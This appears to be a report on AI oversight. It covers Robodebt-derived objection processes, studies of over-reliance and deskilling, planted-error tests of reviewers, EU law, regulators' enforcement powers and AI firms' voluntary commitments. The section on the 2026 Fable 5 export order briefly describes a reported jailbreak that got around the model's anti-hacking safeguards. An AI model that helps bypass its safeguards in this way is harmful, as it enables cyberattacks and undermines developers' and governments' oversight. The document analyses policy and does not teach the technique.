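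The anti-corruption commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One of the four was Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as social services minister. He replied that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. That is a fair point about a busy minister, but the note he signed in February 2015 said the law would need to change, and he could have asked a month later why that was no longer necessary.

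### Drawing out objections before a launch

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a project has already failed and list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The head of the housing agency that wants to rank applicants by software might gather eight colleagues, including two who answer the phones. She asks them to imagine that a year has passed and a newspaper has reported that the software put a family with a disabled child at the back of the queue. Everyone writes for ten minutes before anyone speaks, so that junior staff do not just follow their managers. The group then turns each plausible reason into a test or a change to the system and names someone responsible for it.

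The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used other ways of criticising it. The experiment did not test whether they would have handled an epidemic better. Advocates often claim that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at finding its causes, but that figure comes from a 1989 experiment on how people explain events, which did not involve real projects. Still, a pre-mortem takes an hour, so even a small benefit would justify it.

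A pre-mortem might have helped Robodebt's designers, who had not tested their screens on welfare recipients. It would have revealed little about the legal risks, because the lawyers had already written down why the scheme might fail.

A leader can also appoint a critic to argue against the launch. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a group member who sincerely disagreed prompted more and better ideas than one playing devil's advocate. The head of the agency should look for someone who has real doubts and give her time to investigate them. The critic also needs direct access to documents. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's first view depended on what the department chose to send him.

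A written objection that someone must answer is the method that best fits the Robodebt failure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet ministers receive, with each budget proposal, any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law. It also recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months of receiving it or record why they will not. The 2018 draft was 15 months old by the time the government gave up averaging.

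A smaller organisation could adopt a similar rule. Anyone working on the housing software may send the project's manager a one-page objection, and the manager must reply in writing within ten working days. Both documents go to the person who signs off the launch, and she cannot sign while an objection is unanswered. She may still overrule the objection, but there will be a record that she read it.

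No experiment has measured how often such a rule prevents a bad launch, and the rule may also discourage people from putting doubts on paper. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found the departments' in-house legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). Lawyers under that kind of pressure may write milder advice, so it helps to ask an outside lawyer or auditor the same question. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The anti-corruption commission considers the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman sufficient to prevent the misconduct it found from happening again, though they have not yet been tested on a scheme that a government wants as much as it wanted Robodebt.

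Staff will not object if they expect to suffer for it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who felt silenced after raising concerns, some of whom left the service. In 2014, one manager worried that nobody had tested the robodebt proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and a director who shared her doubts felt there was too little time to stop. *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (The Point, 2026) reports that campaigners again called for stronger whistleblower protection after the corruption findings.

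Legal protection mostly helps people after someone has punished them. Leaders can act earlier by letting staff report problems to someone outside the project, such as an audit committee, and by telling them the outcome. Without that, staff who are still worried may go to the press or, as some employees of AI developers have done, sign an open letter. The royal commission also wanted senior officials to spend time serving the public at the front desk. The evidence for these measures comes from inquiries into failures, so it is a poor guide to how often they work elsewhere.

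### What relying on AI does to people

Over-reliance means trusting individual answers from an AI system too much, while deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without the system. Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place.

Much of the public worry about AI and critical thinking is based on a survey. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. The workers reported putting in less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing", according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those confident in their own ability reported more (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). These are the workers' own opinions, and nobody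 checked their output. An easy task could also produce both high trust and low effort. The survey is a good guide to which staff a manager should watch, namely those who doubt themselves and trust the tool.

A widely reported MIT Media Lab study recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker signs of planning and memory formation than those using a search engine or nothing, according to *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026). Brain recordings are more objective than survey answers, but one would expect less activity when a task gets easier, and the lower activity does not show that the writers were less capable afterwards.

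Experiments can directly measure what people learn while using AI by testing them without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some had no AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, compared with students who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm on the exam. So the design of the tool mattered a great deal, and students' scores with AI did not show how much they had learned.

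Researchers have since found similar effects in adults over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave 354 people fraction problems and let 191 of them, chosen at random, use an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily, though the surprise of losing the tool mid-task may explain some of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that in a programming study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), people randomly given access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It adds that none of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill, and it mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people did better with AI and no worse afterwards.

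In a study with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 11% fewer puzzles per minute without AI than people who had not asked (3.42 versus 3.86). Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker puzzlers asked more often.

These experiments mostly involve people learning something new. The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648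 (22.4%) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and warns that a different mix of patients or the time of year could account for it.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

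| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors go back to working unaided.

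*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller Polish study of six doctors, even found that those who had trained with the software later did better on their own. A hospital manager can reasonably conclude that skill loss in experts is possible but unproven, and that tracking her own doctors' unaided results costs little.

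### Practices that keep people checking

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 alongside two other designs that made people think before relying on an AI, including one that made them wait for its answer. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a manager who chooses by staff preference may well pick a less effective one.

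Judging a claim before seeing the AI's draft takes longer, and it can backfire if the reviewer is usually less accurate than the system and defends her first answer out of pride. An insurer could require it for refusals and a random tenth of other claims. It could also use the records to check whether the tool helps. If handlers who change their answers after seeing the AI's draft are right less often than they were at first, the tool is making their decisions worse.

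*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance on AI. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations that compare the AI's answer with an alternative may work better. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that people recommending exercises learned more from this kind of explanation than when the AI only justified its own choice. Developers can also have the tool show a short criticism of its answer. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* reports that such criticisms can increase scrutiny when people draw up shortlists. However, reviewers may learn to click past them.

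People also need time. In a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people with longer to decide were more likely to move away from an AI's answer when it was wrong. Managers can calculate how much time and staff review requires. If a proper check of an insurance claim takes 12 minutes and a handler can spend six hours a day checking, she can check 30 claims a day. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month, or about 476 per working day, would then need 16 handlers. If it has eight, it should let the tool draft only half the claims, or decide openly which half will go out unchecked.

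Regular practice without AI seems sensible, and one insurer already provides some by sending 5% of claims to handlers working without the tool. No study in this field has established how much practice is enough. AI can also coach people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic conversation while the AI assessed and guided them. Most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average performer ahead of roughly five in six peers. The same paper describes the plain maths chatbot that lowered exam scores. Together, these results suggest that staff should do the part of the work they need to stay good at and let the AI comment on it.

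### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A manager can plant errors to find out whether review works. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The insurer could slip drafts with known mistakes into the handlers' queue and count how many they approve. It would have to remove these drafts before they reach a customer.

Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 1,000 planted errors, or 5%. With so many tests, the true rate is very likely between 4% and 6.5%. If the tool writes 10,000 drafts a month and 4% are wrong, reviewers who catch 5% of the errors stop 20 wrong drafts and let 380 through, which lowers the error rate from 4% to 3.8%. If each review takes three minutes, they spend 500 hours a month on it, or 25 hours for every mistake they stop. Improving the tool so that it made 5% fewer mistakes would protect customers just as well.

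Adding a second reviewer would not help much. If the second also caught 5% of errors, independently of the first, the two would catch just under 10%. It would take 14 such reviewers to catch half the errors, and probably more in practice, because they would tend to miss the same ones.

The manager also needs to know how many correct drafts the reviewers reject. If they reject 5% of those too, they are no better than chance at telling good drafts from bad. If they reject hardly any, the 50 catches show that they can recognize bad drafts, and the catches are worth sorting by type. Reviewers might spot most of the wrong sums and none of the unfair refusals, in which case human review protects only against arithmetic errors.

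A test this large is rarely necessary. If a reviewer catches 5 of 100 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 2% and 11%, so 100 errors are enough to show that she catches far fewer than half. The errors should also be rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A manager who plants errors in every other draft will therefore overestimate how alert her reviewers are. If she plants three errors among 150 files a day, a test with 100 errors takes about seven weeks.

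Staff should know that the test exists, but not which drafts are fake. If the results go into appraisals, reviewers will start rejecting drafts to be safe, or warn each other. A low score usually reflects the workload more than the person, so the first remedy is to halve the queue and test again. If reviewers still catch only 5% of the fake drafts, the organisation should stop counting the review as protection. The Office of Personnel Management's reasoning would allow a US agency to argue that its hiring software is low-risk because an official independently reviews each recommendation. The agency could not honestly argue this if its officials approve 95% of the wrong recommendations.

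### What EU law asks of employers

The European Union weakened its AI literacy requirement in 2026. Article 4 of the *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. They must still take into account what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects.

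The change took effect on 27 July 2026, and the duty remains mandatory, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Governments in the Council had wanted to make it voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted something more prescriptive. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a result. Lawmakers justified this partly by citing the burden on small firms. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

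A company could probably meet the new wording with a sensible course for its claims handlers, even if the handlers then approved 95% of planted errors. Its executives would be wise to keep the results of such tests as well as the attendance list. If a customer sues over a wrong refusal, records of how well reviewers catch mistakes will matter more than a course certificate.

### Whether some loss of skill is a fair price

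Some people would reply that a better tool is often worth the loss of a skill. Few office workers can do long division quickly, and most people accept this because spreadsheets do it for them. If software finds more growths than doctors do, the result with the software on is what matters to the patient.

That argument works when the tool is better and nearly always available. Suppose colonoscopy software adds 7.6 percentage points to detection when it is on, as it did for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and detection falls 6 points below its original level when it is off, as in Poland. A clinic would then find more growths overall only if it used the software in more than 44% of examinations. The two studies counted different growths and followed different doctors, so the 44% is only an illustration. The software added nothing for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so no gain would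 offset any loss of skill.

Trading a skill for a tool's help also looks worse when people need that skill to check the tool. Spreadsheets almost never make arithmetic errors, so their users can safely forget long division. An AI system that drafts refusals sometimes makes mistakes that only an experienced handler would notice. If handlers lose that judgement, the organisation can no longer find those mistakes, and it can't switch the system off because nobody can do the work without it.

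An executive can accept the loss of some skills and protect others. The insurer might let handlers forget how to format a settlement letter, but make sure that enough of them can still decide a disputed claim from the original documents. New recruits need particular care because they have no existing skills to rely on. For their first few months, the insurer could have them settle claims without the tool while an experienced colleague checks their work.

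## What regulators and legislators can order

Every measure described so far depends on someone inside the organisation wanting to take it. Regulators can impose some of the same measures on an unwilling company, and have occasionally cut people off from a popular AI system within days. Their power depends mostly on whether the law already requires the company to ask permission before it starts.

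### Eight legal powers

The table runs roughly from the mildest power to the most drastic, with one use of each.

| Power | Law and body | One use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | EU data protection law (GDPR); Italy's data protection authority, the Garante | Asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected |
| Require tests or audits | New York City's Local Law 144; Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Has made employers obtain bias audits of software that screens job applicants since July 2023 |
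| Attach conditions | GDPR; the Garante | Set terms for ChatGPT's return to Italy in April 2023 |
| Fine | GDPR; the Garante | Fined OpenAI €15m in December 2024 |
| Suspend | California's vehicle code; Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 |
| Recall | US vehicle safety law; National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Investigated Tesla's Autopilot until the company recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 |
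| Order deletion | Federal Trade Commission Act; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models in 2021 |
| Refuse entry to the market | US medical device law; FDA | Had authorised over 1,250 AI-based devices by early 2025, none of them generative, according to Rost |

A recall can leave the product in use. In one recall, Tesla disputed the safety agency's analysis but agreed to update the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention. By the following April the agency was investigating whether the update had worked, because some of the updated cars had crashed.

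Making a company delete models trained on data it should not have used takes away what it gained by breaking the rules. Everalbum had to delete the models it had trained on its customers' photos. But it agreed to this in a settlement, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced the deletion.

New York City's audit law achieved little because the city barely enforced it. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city department had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one breach, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

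The FDA and California's motor vehicle department can block a deployment more easily than chatbot regulators can, because companies must apply to them before starting. An official who doubts a medical device can decline to authorise it, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. In Europe and the United States, a developer can launch a chatbot without prior approval, and a regulator then has to find a legal reason to stop it.

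### Italy and California

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and that it did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

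In mid-April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including a clear privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of them to restore access on 28 April. The Garante fined the company 20 months later. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose. The developers may have found another tool or a way back to ChatGPT. If they returned to ChatGPT, the order protected their data less than it appeared to.

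DeepSeek was harder for the Garante to restrict. When the Garante questioned the company, it replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, two days after asking its questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so an Italian company could still run the model on its own computers.

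The Californian case began on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department had learned of the dragging from another agency. A review that Cruise commissioned found that its staff had shown officials a video of the crash over a poor connection without pointing out the dragging.

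Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs in December, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year after that. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never brought driverless taxis back to California. The crash would have hurt the company anyway, but Cruise might have kept enough trust to return if it had described the whole crash on the first day.

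### What the European Commission can do about frontier models

The Commission would normally use its new powers over providers of general-purpose models in order, starting with a request for documents and ending with a fine. If the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if officials want to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole EU, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to comply with the law, reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

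The request in the third step is close to an order, because a provider that ignores it can be fined for that alone, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The €15m figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500m. For a developer with a turnover of €40bn, the maximum would be €1.2bn. If the disputed model earned €100m a week (an invented figure), the fine would equal 12 weeks' revenue from it, so the developer could in principle pay and keep selling the model.

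The Commission may also talk to the provider before it requests anything. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them legally binding.

By the start of December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers. A fine within the first four months would be surprising, because officials must first send the provider their preliminary findings and let it reply. Under the EU's law on online platforms, for example, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120m almost two years later.

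National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but lawmakers have delayed these rules. The Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Rost describes repeated delays to the technical standards companies would rely on, and notes that 14 of the 27 member states had named no national authority by the deadline.

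Companies can fairly complain if they must comply before the standards exist, but the burden of the extra time falls on the people these systems evaluate. An employer who begins ranking applicants by software in January 2027 will have no duty under these rules until December to have a competent person oversee it. Amodei's question about what anyone would do with the extra time applies to this delay too. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027 and the authorities still lack staff, lawmakers will hear the same case for postponing again.

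### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to take a frontier model off the market. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against use for hacking. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

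The order covered foreigners living in the United States, because US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as exporting it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order included the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer rather than try to sort people by nationality. Some firms had probably built Fable 5 into their sales software or coding tools and had to find out which of these had stopped working. Anthropic's older models remained available, so a firm that had tested one as a fallback could switch to it.

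The evidence that the Commerce Department gave the order is good. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies. The information behind the order apparently came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos.

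The reasons are less clear. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, but he gave no details. Anthropic said officials had described only one narrow method, in which a user asks the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. The government has not publicly explained what changed in three days.

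Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials more willing to act, but nobody has produced evidence that it caused the order.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, and that the export rules do not cover remote access. In November the department issued a rule on remote access to advanced computer chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American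 Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), but it concerns chips and servers, so it does not settle the question for models. The order ended within weeks, so no court had to rule on it.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Customers began to regain access on 1 July. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side published what the analysis found or what Anthropic changed, if anything, so other developers cannot tell what would lead to the same order against them, and outsiders cannot judge whether the controls made anyone safer.

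### What Washington asked for instead

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. National security agencies would first build a classified test of a model's hacking ability, Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A licensing scheme would need a statute to be lawful, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a scheme that lacked one.

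OpenAI, the next developer to have a model ready, said on 26 June that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and giving access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying a report by The Information, quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". It also reports that Lutnick phoned the company to warn it against going ahead until more agencies had agreed.

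No public order compelled OpenAI to comply, but Anthropic's best models had been offline for two weeks, which any chief executive would have noticed. Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI also worried that cybersecurity professionals would have to wait for a model they could use to defend systems.

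Officials finalised the framework in August but had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may see it, and whether a developer that takes part can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which can test only what developers choose to give it. Conner and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice.

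The government also has few people to test AI models. The Commerce Department's centre for assessing them receives $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians will alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

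### What the state laws require

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Another California bill, SB 813, takes a different approach. The table describes SB 813 as introduced in 2025 and New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 813 (California, a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | Much the same group | Any developer that chooses to seek certification |
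| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None; private bodies approved by the state would certify models |
| Consequence | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeat violations | Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits |
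| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not applicable |
| Can the state stop a release? | No | No | No |

New York came closest to banning the release of dangerous models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

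SB 53 does restrict releases in one indirect way, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to hold back a model above some threshold, releasing that model is a violation. But the $1m penalty is a weak deterrent, since a company with $500m in annual revenue, the smallest these duties apply to, earns that much in about 18 hours. The company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

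### Whether anyone can compel a frontier developer

Rost's April 2026 claim that nobody can compel a frontier developer to change or withdraw a deployment was slightly too strong even then, because Italy had come close to doing so in 2023, though only within its own borders and on privacy grounds. Two months after Rost wrote, Lutnick's letter led to the worldwide withdrawal of two frontier models in one evening. Since August, the Commission has had powers written for this purpose, though it has yet to use the strongest.

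No US law clearly allows an official to hold back a frontier model because it is unsafe. The state laws above don't give officials that power, and the UK's institute doesn't have it either. Nobody in the United States or Europe can make a developer prove that a frontier model is safe before launching it, as the maker of a medical device must. The September White House accord, which six companies signed, creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some groups, including business leaders, now want Congress to supply the missing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the business leaders' proposals.

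### Objections to stronger powers

Rules can favour the largest firms, because the cost of complying hardly grows with a firm's size. If a yearly audit cost $2m, a company with $500m in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on the audit and one with $10m would spend 20%. A $500m revenue threshold like California's removes most of this disadvantage, but it doesn't limit large firms' influence over what the rules contain. Critics quoted by Rost say industry had better access than civil society groups when the EU drew up its code of practice for general-purpose models. Under SB 813, certifiers that depend on developers for business would also have a reason to be lenient.

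Political pressure on AI companies worries groups that usually disagree. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to block a model's revenue can extract concessions, first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. Secrecy makes this easier. The Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable 5 ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate. The remedy would be a statute with published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic has asked for a process of this kind, though American courts would probably also consider whether such a licence restricts free speech.

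Agencies can issue emergency orders within weeks, but fines and new rules take years. The Garante acted ten days after the ChatGPT breach, California 22 days after the crash, and Lutnick three days after Fable 5's release. Emergency orders are quick because the official does not have to prove the case first, which also makes them more likely to be wrong. A law could make them expire after, say, 30 days unless the agency has published its evidence.

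RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that federal holds slow American developers and help Chinese ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions on Anthropic. An 18-day suspension probably reduced American developers' lead only slightly. Repeated holds of unknown length would reduce it more, since customers would hesitate to build on a model that might be withdrawn.

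The hardest objection is that there is no agreed standard that a model must pass. Anthropic says no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for recall would halt almost all new releases. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish the level of computing or capability that triggers a review, so developers at least know when to expect one.

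To judge the risk from a jailbreak, officials could give the same hacking tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5 and to the best models already on sale, then publish the scores but not the tasks. If Fable 5 did no better, suspending it would have protected nobody, because attackers could have switched to another model. If it did much better, Anthropic would have had little reason to object.

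## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

No US law clearly lets an official hold back an unsafe frontier model, so a lot depends on what developers have promised. Since 2023, AI companies have made several sets of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make or keep. Most companies have published at least some of what they said they would, though often with little detail, and they have done worse at testing models and sharing information. The leading developers have loosened their promises to hold a model back.

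### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

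At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counts four that joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments therefore allow a comparison of how the same companies treated the two promises.

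### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each quoted from the White House text, and scored the 16 companies by the share of indicators each met. They counted only evidence the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

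One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. To meet it, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, authority to act on risks, or both. Google and Inflection met the indicator. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch checks and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored zero. A zero could mean that a team lacked authority or that the company had never publicly described that authority.

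The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract of Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Mark AI-made sound and pictures so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and what they suit | 64% |
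| Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy, child safety and AI safety | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have people inside and outside the company try to make models do harm | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change, and public education | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
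| Security of model weights | Guard unreleased weights against theft | 17% |

The highest score, for provenance, overstates how well the companies did. Fourteen got full marks, many because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%.

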